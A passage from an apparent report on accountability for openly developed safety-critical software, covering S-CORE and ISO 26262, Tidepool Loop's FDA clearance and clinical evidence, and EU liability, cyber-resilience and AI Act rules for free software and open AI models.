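ISO 26262 covers distributed development, in which several companies build parts of a system. The central document for these projects is the development interface agreement, in which the customer and supplier set out who does each safety activity and who provides which evidence. If an analysis the supplier was supposed to provide is missing, the customer can point to the agreement.

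S-CORE's plan leaves out all five documents that this section requires, on the grounds that "distributed development is not how the project is organized", since all contributors count as members of the project team.

This makes practical sense because an interface agreement assumes a supplier who has promised work to a customer, and someone who sends in a patch has promised nothing. Signing agreements with every contributor would be impossible, and trying to would drive most of them away. Once a qualified committer merges a patch, the project treats it as its own work and applies the same rules, tests and reviews regardless of who wrote it. A carmaker does something similar when it brings contractors into its own team and makes them follow its process.

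The comparison with a carmaker fails because S-CORE's committers work for different companies, some of which compete, and any of these companies can move its engineers to other work. A carmaker can tell its contractors what to do, replace them if they do it badly, and take responsibility for the result. The plan is also inconsistent about contributors. It includes them in the team when it addresses whether the project needs interface agreements, but treats their competence as irrelevant when it sets out what team members must know.

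Suppose an engineer at one supplier proposes a change to the code that passes messages. A file owner at a second supplier approves it, and a committer at a carmaker merges it. The changed code occasionally loses a message, and in another carmaker's vehicle the brake warning fails to appear. The repository shows who wrote, approved and merged the change, which helps engineers find the fault and improve the review. But at least under the project's own rules, none of the three companies has promised the second carmaker anything, so this record does not give that carmaker anyone to hold responsible.

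The one-team rule therefore determines who must check a change without settling who is accountable for it. S-CORE's handbook warns that "no commercial entity assumes liability" for what the project provides, and that the vehicle programme remains responsible for the safety of the finished system. The platform is meant as a basis for commercial distributions and is not ready for direct use in a production car.

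A carmaker that wants a supplier to share the responsibility would have to buy such a distribution, and the two companies would then need the interface agreement that the project left out. The distributor could reuse S-CORE's requirements, tests and audit records, which might save it years of work. But it would also take responsibility for decisions by committers it does not employ, so it would have to check for itself how well they followed the plan.

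## Tidepool Loop: a patient-built insulin controller reaches the US regulator

In medicine, the American nonprofit Tidepool has already taken responsibility for a program that outsiders wrote. The program, Loop, is an iPhone app that controls an insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes and their families created it for themselves, and thousands relied on it before any regulator had examined it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Tidepool's version in January 2023.

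People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Without enough insulin, their blood glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or death. An insulin pump delivers a continuous background dose, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly for meals.

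### How Loop chooses a dose

The FDA's clearance letter and Tidepool's summary of its application, both of which Innolitics republishes, describe the algorithm in outline. Every five minutes, the app goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the latest value from a glucose sensor under the skin.
2. It forecasts glucose for the next six hours, about as long as a dose of rapid-acting insulin keeps working. The forecast combines the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrates the user has entered and the recent trend, with a correction for errors in earlier forecasts.
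3. It raises or lowers the pump's basal rate to bring glucose towards the user's target range.
4. If the current reading or any forecast value is below a safety limit, it suspends insulin and recommends no bolus.

Insulin given now does little at first and then works for hours, so the later part of the forecast matters most for the next dose. The algorithm uses a second threshold, which equals the safety limit for the first three hours and then rises to the middle of the target range by the sixth hour. With a safety limit of 75 mg/dL and a target of 100 to 115, the threshold rises from 75 to 107.5. A forecast of 90 at six hours is therefore too low to justify more insulin, although 90 at two hours is acceptable.

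The user still has to enter meals and, in Tidepool's version, confirm every bolus. A user's mistake can do as much harm as a software bug. If someone needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate and types 60 grams instead of 6, the app will recommend several units too many.

### Nobody was the manufacturer

Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop in 2015. They published the source code, and each user built a copy and installed it on a phone. In effect, each user made a medical device for one patient and accepted the risk. Since nobody supplied a finished device, no company had to keep complaint records, report injuries or organise a recall.

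The hardware was also risky. Loop first worked with old Medtronic pumps because they had a security flaw that let them accept unsecured remote commands. Tidepool (2018) complained that people had to buy these pumps out of warranty on sites such as eBay. Tidepool also stresses that community Loop uses pumps and sensors off-label, in ways the FDA has not cleared.

Volunteers warn each other about problems. Before a major iPhone update in 2025, the community support site Loop and Learn (2025) told users to delay installing it because developers had found faults, including a problem with giving a bolus, and reminded them that "it's a medical device." But such a warning reaches only people who follow the forums, and nobody has a list of everyone who runs the app.

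In 2018 Tidepool estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 people used Loop. According to Tidepool, the FDA wanted an organisation to take responsibility for supporting Loop and tracking its safety. Tidepool volunteered, but only for its own version. It hired Schwamb, the lead maintainer, so it had someone who knew why the code worked as it did.

### What Tidepool added

Tidepool applied through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Tidepool compared its device to Control-IQ, a commercial controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. The review took 767 days. Clearance permits a company to sell the device for a stated use but does not give its software an integrity level like those in IEC 61508.

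| Area | What Tidepool did |
|---|---|
| Settings | Limited the target range to 87–180 mg/dL and the safety limit to 67–110, with warnings well inside those bounds |
| Risk analysis | Traced each hazard it identified to a design control, and checked that the control worked |
| Human factors | Had 51 trained participants use the final design in simulated conditions |
| Software tests | Ran more than 2,900 automated test cases on every build, as well as manual tests |
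| Compatible devices | Wrote specifications for pumps and sensors, and tested against simulated and real ones |
| Complaints | Planned with device makers who would investigate and report each malfunction |

Tidepool also has a quality system, the procedures a manufacturer uses to control its work. US rules require the company to review, approve and record every design change, even one that needs no new application. The community's developers, by contrast, can change their app whenever they agree on a change.

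The FDA also reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding new pumps and sensors. If a pump met the criteria agreed in advance, Tidepool could add it without another application. This is a sensible way to avoid the recertification delays that Red Hat's customers and ThreadX's users face, although it covers a narrow kind of change. The arrangement also let the FDA clear Tidepool Loop before any pump on sale was ready to work with it.

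### Software of unknown provenance

Tidepool tested its software under IEC 62304, the main standard for developing and maintaining medical software. The standard has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. Community Loop fits the second description.

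IEC 62304 grades software from class A, which cannot contribute to injury, to class C, which could contribute to death or serious injury. An insulin controller would ordinarily belong in class C. For a SOUP component in that class, the manufacturer has to

- identify the component, its maker and the exact version;
- specify what the device needs it to do, and what it needs in order to run;
- consider what happens if it fails or gives a wrong result, and check its published bug list for dangerous faults;
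- provide a defence where the risk requires one;
- plan how to deal with its updates, fixes and eventual obsolescence.

This takes considerably less work than Route 3S, because the manufacturer does not have to review all the component's code. It works well for components such as a Bluetooth library, because if the library fails and the phone loses contact with the pump, the pump can return to its programmed basal rate.

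A wrong dose calculation is much harder to catch from outside, so the SOUP rules offer little help with the dosing algorithm. Tidepool did not specify in its summary how it classified the code it inherited, but the tests and hazard analysis suggest that it treated the algorithm as its own work. IEC 62304 has a separate path for legacy software, but only for products already legally on the market, which community Loop was not.

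Tidepool gave the FDA a list of every software component, including the open-source ones, and recorded whether each still had support. The iPhone's operating system also counts as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), so when Apple changes it, Tidepool has to assess the effect on Tidepool Loop. People who use the community version rely on volunteers to notice such changes.

### The Loop study

Tidepool relied for clinical evidence on people who were already using community Loop or about to start. The Jaeb Center for Health Research, which runs diabetes trials, followed them from 2019. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) covers 558 new users aged 1 to 71 over six months. Their phones uploaded glucose and dosing data, and participants received a weekly message with questions about serious events.

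The average share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 67% to 73%, or by about an hour and a half a day. Thirty-five people had 51 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, in which they were too impaired to treat themselves or had a seizure. The rate was 18.7 episodes per 100 person-years, compared with a rate of 181 in the three months before the study. Nobody had confirmed ketoacidosis.

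The improvement in glucose is believable, since it appeared on the first day and lasted. The tenfold fall in severe hypoglycaemia is much less certain. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, while the researchers checked the later ones against a strict definition. Some people may also have started using Loop after a few bad months and might have improved anyway.

Tidepool's summary reports that people with recent episodes had fewer on Loop. In the group it analysed, the rate for these 26 people fell from about 1,290 episodes per 100 person-years to 155. But the rate for the 149 people without a recent episode rose from zero to 22. Chance alone would move both rates in these directions, because people selected for an unusually bad or good three months tend to have more typical results afterwards.

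The study had no control group, and the participants were not typical patients. About 70% of those who gave their income had at least $100,000 a year, and average glucose control was already good. The researchers left out 241 of the 799 new users who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data. If people who struggled with Loop were more likely to stop sending data, the results look too favourable.

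The study was also a poor match for the eventual product. Of the 872 new and existing users in Tidepool's submission, only 175 were at least six years old, took one of the two named insulins and stayed within Tidepool's new limits at least 90% of the time. The limits made the product safer but left less evidence about people who used it as Tidepool intended.

None of the 175 had a seizure, lost consciousness or developed ketoacidosis, but the published rates imply only about 54 person-years of follow-up. By the arithmetic used earlier for failure-free running, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5 per 100 person-years, at 95% confidence. Among all new users in the submission, the rate of seizures and loss of consciousness was 3.5 per 100 person-years, so the absence of such events among the 175 does not show that the limits helped.

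It was also hard to tell which episodes Loop had caused. Lum and colleagues attribute one of the 51 to Loop, while Tidepool's summary, which covers a slightly larger group of new users, attributes none. Tidepool staff reviewed the episodes with the Jaeb Center. The summary's text reports one case of ketoacidosis among new users, but its table reports none.

### The CREATE trial

Unlike the Loop study, CREATE, a randomised trial of another open-source system, had a control group. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that participants at four sites in New Zealand used either an automated system called AnyDANA-loop or a pump and sensor without automation. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and everyone knew which treatment they had.

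Burnside and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022. Of 97 children and adults, 44 got the automated system. Their time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's fell from 58% to 55%. After adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours a day. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

Despite its name, AnyDANA-loop ran an algorithm from OpenAPS, a separate patient-led project. CREATE is therefore good evidence that patients can write an effective dosing algorithm, but not that Loop's is safe. It was also too small to measure rare harm. Forty-four people over 24 weeks is about 20 person-years, so zero episodes of severe hypoglycaemia are compatible with a rate of up to 15 per 100 person-years. Study staff supplied the equipment and trained the participants, so conditions were safer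 than they would be for someone building an app at home.

Later studies are also encouraging but limited. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a crossover trial in which a related Android app and commercial systems had similar results, but the trial included only 20 people and four weeks of treatment. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) found the same in young Canadians, some of whom used Loop. That study used existing records, so differences between the families who chose each system could have affected the result.

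### From an app to a pump

After clearance, Tidepool still needed a pump. It had announced partnerships with Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, and with Medtronic. By 2023 Medtronic and Tidepool had dropped their joint project, and Insulet was putting its resources into its own automated system, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*.

The engineering company DEKA brought the algorithm to market another way, by rewriting Tidepool Loop in a different programming language and building it into its own pump. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for this version, DEKA's engineers tested matching pieces of code from the two versions side by side, then ran both versions through about a million random simulated days of meals, exercise and sensor faults.

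The results were equivalent on 99.76% of those days. On the other 0.24%, about 2,400 days, tiny rounding differences pushed a number across a fixed threshold and changed the result. DEKA reviewed every case and concluded that its software had behaved as expected. This is strong evidence that the new code does what the old code did, but the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

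DEKA also relied on the Loop study, although 90% of the new users in Lum and colleagues' analysis had used only Omnipod pumps. The FDA acknowledged that it was still uncertain how either version would perform in a broader population. It had planned to order a safety study of Tidepool Loop in ordinary use, but the study had not begun because the product was not yet on sale. The FDA said it would also order one for DEKA's version.

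Sequel Med Tech sells DEKA's pump as part of a product called twiist. HCPLive (2025) gives 7 July 2025 as the US launch date, and HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide* reports that wider sales followed a controlled launch. Tidepool describes the algorithm in twiist as "an equivalent version" of its own. Tidepool's original app seems never to have been sold by itself. Patients who use twiist rely on an algorithm that volunteers designed, but a company wrote the code in their pump and must handle their complaints.

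### Two versions of Loop

Community Loop's June 2026 version added support for another make of pump and two more sensors, according to LoopKit's *Releases* (2026). Volunteers can add a pump without its manufacturer's agreement, whereas the cleared version works only with devices that have passed its tests. The Nightscout Foundation, which supports open-source diabetes software, has backed volunteers preparing Loop for Insulet's newest pump, the Omnipod 5. Someone who wants Loop's algorithm on an Omnipod still has to build the community app.

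Tidepool publishes its code, so the community can use its improvements, but combining the two versions has become a big job. *Tidepool sync 2026-05-11* (loopkitdev, 2026) proposed bringing Tidepool's changes into 18 parts of the community app. One part had 409 new commits and 18 source code conflicts.

A volunteer tested the combined version on spare phones and on the phone that controlled their own insulin. When their glucose was rising, they raised the basal rate from 0.65 to 1 unit an hour, and Loop cancelled the change at its next cycle. The app also froze with one Medtronic pump. Developers fixed the freeze, and in a later build the manual rate stayed in place. This kind of testing finds faults quickly, but those faults can harm the tester.

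### Should unregulated use count as evidence?

Tidepool calls the evidence from community users a "cornerstone" of its clearance. One could object that the FDA rewarded people for bypassing its protections. In a normal device trial, an ethics board reviews the risks beforehand and staff monitor the participants. Loop's early users, some of them small children whose parents had built the app, had neither protection. Accepting their data might also tempt a company to publish a risky product as a hobby project, let users find the faults, and use the results to apply for clearance.

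This objection is weaker against the Loop study than against the years before it. Participants had already chosen Loop, so observing them added little risk, and refusing the data would not have protected anyone already using the app. An ethics board approved the study, and Tidepool lists an August 2018 meeting with the FDA about the protocol, months before enrolment began. The study also included people with recent severe hypoglycaemia, whom trials often exclude although they may have the most to gain.

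The earlier years of use could not have supported the same claims because nobody had counted the people who tried Loop and gave up, or who came to harm. Even in the study, participants ran several variants of the app, so their experience could not have supported a proven-in-use case for one fixed version.

Records of informal use are more useful for finding hazards than for estimating how often they occur. Tidepool gave the FDA an analysis of the bugs that community users had reported, and said it had changed its design to deal with known problems. One report of a dangerous fault is enough reason for a designer to guard against it, even if nobody knows how many people were using the app.

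The FDA's decision to accept the study and require more data after launch seems reasonable, although the follow-up was late because the product took so long to reach the market. In October 2026 the FDA cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that this followed a 13-week trial of the finished product in 307 adults, whose time in range rose from 57% to 73% with no severe hypoglycaemia.

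## European law: who answers for software and models given away free

The FDA wanted an organisation to answer for Loop, and Tidepool volunteered. In the EU, three recent laws determine who is responsible for a digital product, even if it contains components that nobody sells. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people injured by defective products, and the AI Act covers AI models and systems. All three place less of the burden on people who give their work away and more on companies that do business with it. But their exemptions differ, so a company that releases an AI model's weights may be exempt under one law and fully responsible under another.

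### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, if supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It deals with protection against attackers, and other laws cover other dangers. Cars, medical devices and certified aviation equipment have their own security rules and are largely outside the Act, so it has little direct effect on a car's brake warning or an insulin pump. It does cover heating controllers, home appliances and most industrial equipment.

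How much the Act demands depends on a person's role:

| | Manufacturer | Steward | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A person or company that sells the software or makes money through it | An organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use | Someone who supplies code but does not control releases |
| Before release | Assesses security risks, designs against them, keeps technical documents and applies the CE mark | Writes a security policy; may not apply the CE mark | Nothing |
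| Vulnerabilities | Fixes them for a support period, normally at least five years | Encourages developers to handle and disclose them well | Nothing |
| Attacks in progress | Reports exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Reports exploited vulnerabilities if it takes part in development, and incidents that hit its development systems | Nothing |
| Maximum fine | 15 million euros, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover if higher | None | None |

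A manufacturer assumes responsibility for its product's compliance when it draws up the declaration of conformity. The Act therefore creates a party accountable for security, which safety assessors often fail to find in open projects. A steward makes no such declaration. Individuals who publish free software without making money from it have no duties under the Act, even if they run the whole project, because only an organisation can be a steward.

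In July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance on these roles. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), those who publish free software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution are responsible for it. Under the March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), technical permissions such as commit access are not enough to make someone responsible for a project, so a committer can merge a patch without taking on that responsibility.

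Making money is harder to define. Charging for the software counts, and so does using it to sell something else. In the draft's examples, a free VPN app is commercial if users can pay through it for extra servers, but a free command-line tool does not become commercial just because its author also sells training. Donations normally don't count, unless only donors get the security updates.

Many companies sell one edition of a program and give away an almost identical one. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has only a steward's duties for the free one. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the law is less clear. The English version defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to stop a company from being both. The French version has "autre que le fabricant" (other than *the* manufacturer), which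 seems to allow both roles, but not for the same product. All the language versions have equal force, so the concession depends on the guidance, which the Commission can revise.

The Eclipse Foundation sells ThreadX's safety manuals, but it is probably still a steward because the Act exempts non-profits that spend any surplus on their non-profit aims.

### A security hole in a boiler controller

Suppose a company makes a connected boiler controller that runs Zephyr. Nobody sells Zephyr, so it has no CE mark for the company to check. The company must still exercise due diligence to ensure that Zephyr does not compromise the controller's security. The Act's preamble suggests checking the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, and running extra tests, with more effort for riskier components. The company is responsible for the controller and must deal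 with vulnerabilities in every component inside it, but as Orrick explains, it does not become responsible for Zephyr's own compliance.

Two years later the company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in Zephyr's network code. It then has to:

1. send an early warning to the national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
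3. tell its affected customers, and report the flaw to Zephyr's maintainers;
4. fix the flaw, normally through a free update, and share any fix it has written with the maintainers;
5. send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

If Zephyr has a steward that takes part in development, the steward must also report the attack, but the engineer who wrote the faulty line does not have to. Fermigier adds that a manufacturer need only report a flaw in code that its product contains and can reach. So the company has to know which parts of Zephyr it uses, as it must for a safety case anyway.

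The Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", which is awkward for certified equipment because a fix may take months to get from Zephyr's main branch to a safety release. Under the Act, a pure security fix usually does not count as a substantial modification, so the company need not repeat its conformity assessment. But that rule does not bind an assessor working to IEC 61508, who may still want an impact analysis and new test results. The Act also requires companies to keep security updates separate from new features where they can, which should make that analysis a little easier. The boiler company probably needs a stopgap that its assessor has approved in advance, such as turning off the network connection and running the boiler locally.

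A company that sells an appliance with ThreadX's certified 2021-era network software will normally have to deal with vulnerabilities in that software for a support period of at least five years, whatever the foundation does.

Thousands of companies may repeat much the same checks on the same free components. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes to assess free components against some or all of the security requirements. Developers, integrators, users or public authorities could start an assessment or pay for it. This would pool the work, much as ELISA tries to do for safety, but an attestation would not make anyone the component's manufacturer. In September 2026 Fermigier reported that no such programme existed yet and that the EU had not published any harmonised standards for the Act.

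The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and they cover older products only if someone substantially modifies those products after that date. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* left both dates unchanged in July 2026.

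### What the foundations won, and who is unhappy

The Commission's original 2022 proposal did not include the category of steward. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and others warned in an open letter that the proposal would discourage open-source development. The final text met many of their objections. Fermigier, who writes from within the free-software community, thinks the Act and the guidance now spare individual contributors and projects that make no money.

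Foundations have since begun explaining the rules. A working group at the Eclipse Foundation published a 25-page white paper for stewards, but heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the white paper does not apply to most open-source projects, which have no company or foundation behind them. In June 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it.

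Some volunteers think the category of steward fits them badly. CPANSec, a security group for the archive of Perl software, told the Commission that individual maintainers publish the archive's packages themselves, and that the organisation hosting the packages is a hobby project that neither wants to do more than host them nor is able to. CPANSec wanted the guidance to recognise bodies that support a project without publishing it.

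The other complaint is about money. According to Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von OSSS* (2026), a brief from Germany's informatics society, about 73% of German companies use open-source components, but only about half of those help to develop them. The Act makes a manufacturer send its fix to the maintainer but doesn't make it pay anyone to review the fix, so an unpaid maintainer of a popular library could receive a lot more work.

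The exemptions also leave some users less protected. They make sense for a component like Zephyr, because the boiler company has to deal with the flaw whoever wrote it. They work less well for a finished program that people download straight from a volunteer, because there is no integrator to deal with flaws. A large company that gives away such a program can also be its steward, and no authority can fine a steward for breaching the Act.

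### Liability without fault

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. National courts will hear claims under national laws, which each member state must align with the directive.

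The directive imposes strict liability. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes death, injury, and harm to private property or data. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link.

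A safety certificate therefore gives a manufacturer less legal protection than an engineer might expect. If a rare timing bug gets past every test and exida's assessment and then injures someone, having followed a good process does not by itself defeat the claim. The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but this defence will seldom cover ordinary software bugs.

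The European Union's legislators settled an old dispute by classifying software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They also count software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

The EU Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

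The exclusion protects the volunteer but not the company that uses the volunteer's work. If Zephyr loses an alarm message, the boiler overheats and the owner suffers burns, the owner can claim from the boiler company as if the company had written Zephyr itself. The company cannot avoid liability by blaming the open-source project, and under the directive it cannot recover the money from the project.

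If the boiler company had bought an operating system from a commercial supplier, the owner could also have claimed from the supplier, and the company could have asked the supplier to share the cost.

Sometimes there is no integrator. If a parent in Europe builds community Loop from free code and it gives a child too much insulin, nobody has sold the family a product. The family could still sue under ordinary national law, but would have to prove that a particular developer was at fault. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

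### Free weights that attract paying customers

The line is much less clear for a company that publishes a language model's weights for free but earns money from a hosted version and from contracts with large customers. Suppose someone runs the free weights at home, asks about a medicine, and takes the dangerously wrong dose the model gives. Can they claim compensation from the company?

The company could first argue that a file of weights is not a product. The file is a list of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it, so perhaps it is information, like source code. This argument looks weaker if the company also supplies the program, because the two together are software in the ordinary sense. No court can have ruled on the question under the directive, because the directive does not apply yet.

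The company could also claim the exclusion for free and open-source software. Its licence would have to let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. Some "open" licences would probably not qualify because they forbid certain uses or exclude large competitors. Even with an unrestricted licence, if the training code and data are secret, a claimant could argue that the company has not shared the model's source.

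The company's position is worst on the remaining question, whether its activity is commercial. A business can supply something commercially without charging for it. If a food company's free sample poisons a shopper, the sample is still the company's product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view of the old rules in *Veedfald* (2001), which concerned a defective fluid that a public hospital had made to flush a donated kidney. The patient paid nothing, but the court held that the activity was still economic even though it was publicly funded. A company that releases weights to win customers seems to have a stronger commercial motive than that hospital did.

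The company would cite the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a free community edition is not on the market. But the European Commission's draft guidance on that Act explicitly stated that it did not apply to other EU laws. A court could reasonably rule either way, so a cautious company should assume that it is liable.

The same company may have few duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act generally does not cover purely remote services, so it would not cover the hosted version. If the weights count as free and open-source software, the company has at most a steward's duties for them. If a licence restriction disqualifies them, the company cannot be their steward and could have a manufacturer's full duties. A developer that forbids dangerous uses of its model might therefore take on more obligations than one that allows all uses. The Act also defines software as "computer code", and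 it is unclear whether weights meet that definition. The Commission may issue more guidance on how this Act and the AI Act fit together.

### What "as is" can do

Nearly every open-source licence disclaims responsibility. The MIT licence, which covers ThreadX, provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and denies liability for any claim arising from it. This disclaimer is most effective against a company that takes the code under the licence. If a bug forces the boiler company to make an expensive recall, the disclaimer will usually stop it from arguing that the developer had promised working code.

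National law limits what a disclaimer can exclude. In Germany, for instance, nobody can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. A disclaimer is also a private arrangement, so it does not release a manufacturer or steward from duties to a regulator.

The "as is" disclaimer gives even less protection against a claim by an injured person. The boiler's owner never accepted Zephyr's licence, and the directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability to injured people by contract. If a volunteer escapes strict liability, it is because of the exclusion for non-commercial software, not the disclaimer. If the AI company is supplying its model commercially, the disclaimer will not protect it from liability either.

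A warning that a model is unsuitable for medical advice may help slightly more, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents a product when they decide how much safety people could expect. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Businesses can still use disclaimers to settle which of them bears a loss. The directive lets a small software company and a manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not recover the cost of a claim from the software company. The injured person gets paid whether or not the businesses have such an agreement.

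### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* includes models that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must

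- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information about the model to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The provider of a free and open model is exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows use, modification and redistribution, and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The copyright policy and the summary are still required.

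This exempts providers from the documents most useful for assurance. An integrator can run and test an open model, but cannot learn from the weights how the developer tested it or where it failed. The published information may fill some of this gap, depending on how much the developer chooses to write.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider that gives away the weights of such a model still has all the ordinary duties, and must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

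The AI Act's preamble also denies the exemption to anyone who makes money from the model, including through support or other related services. A literal reading could exclude the company with the hosted version, although the Cyber Resilience Act treats optional paid support as harmless.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models.

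### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on new data. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a firmer rule, stating that modifiers become providers only above that threshold and that even then their duties are largely limited to documenting the modification.

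To see how high the threshold is, take an open model with 100 billion parameters whose original training took 3 × 10^25 operations. It is well above the line for systemic risk. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. Somebody fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^7 tokens, with the factor of six included, gives 6 × 10^18 operations

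One third of the original compute is 10^25 operations, about 1.7 million times what the actual job uses. The modifier would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach it. The actual job would take one AI chip about four hours at a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, although a model of this size would need several chips to hold it. This little fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

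If the modifier cannot estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 500,000 times what this job needs. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to qualify.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a much better test than compute. A company that modifies a product and sells it becomes a manufacturer if the change alters the product's purpose or raises its security risk in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee, however little work the change took. Deleting the one line that checks passwords would be enough. SGS-TÜV Saar applied similar logic when it withdrew FileX's certificate over some deleted code. Compute is easier to measure than risk, which is presumably why it appeals to the Commission, but it is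 a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

Responsibility for the modified model depends on what the modifier does with it. A company that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU is the provider of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company takes on the duties for the system. The system duties are heavy if the system is high-risk, as it would be if the model controlled a safety function in a medical device that needs outside assessment. The company is also liable for injuries under the new directive.

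The original developer can avoid the model duties by clearly excluding the EU, as Tencent did in its licence for the Hunyuan-Large model. A company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market anyway becomes the model's provider as well.

If a hobbyist modifies a model and uploads the altered weights for free, hardly anyone is legally responsible for those weights. The hobbyist uses far less compute than the threshold, sells nothing, and is outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and the liability directive. The original developer must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of the model it released, which arguably include the risk that people will remove its safeguards. But it can do so only before release, because it cannot recall or repair copies on other people's computers.

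## BLOOM, Apertus and distributed training: AI models built by many hands

A hobbyist who uploads altered weights is modifying a model that somebody else built, but other models are built by many people from the start. Some come from research collaborations whose members share the work of choosing data and writing code, and others from training runs in which strangers lend their computers over the internet.

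### BLOOM: a thousand volunteers and nobody to sign

In July 2022, a research workshop called BigScience released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the year-long workshop. More than a thousand volunteers signed up, and *BLOOM* (2022) describes the workshop as "a collaboration of hundreds of researchers". The researchers trained the model for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government.

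BigScience split into about thirty working groups on topics such as data, model design, evaluation and ethics. Its main decision about data was to let people who knew a language choose many of that language's sources, and to take only part of the text from a general web crawl. The resulting dataset, ROOTS, covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

BLOOM's licence was also new. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, but it bans a list of uses, including giving medical advice, and anyone who shares a modified version must keep the bans. These bans resemble assumptions of use, but BigScience made no safety claim for the permitted uses.

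The licence names the BigScience participants as the licensor. To enforce a ban, one or more of them would have to find the offender and bring a case, presumably at their own expense. Nobody seems to have done so publicly. The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but a downloaded copy of BLOOM runs without contacting an outside server.

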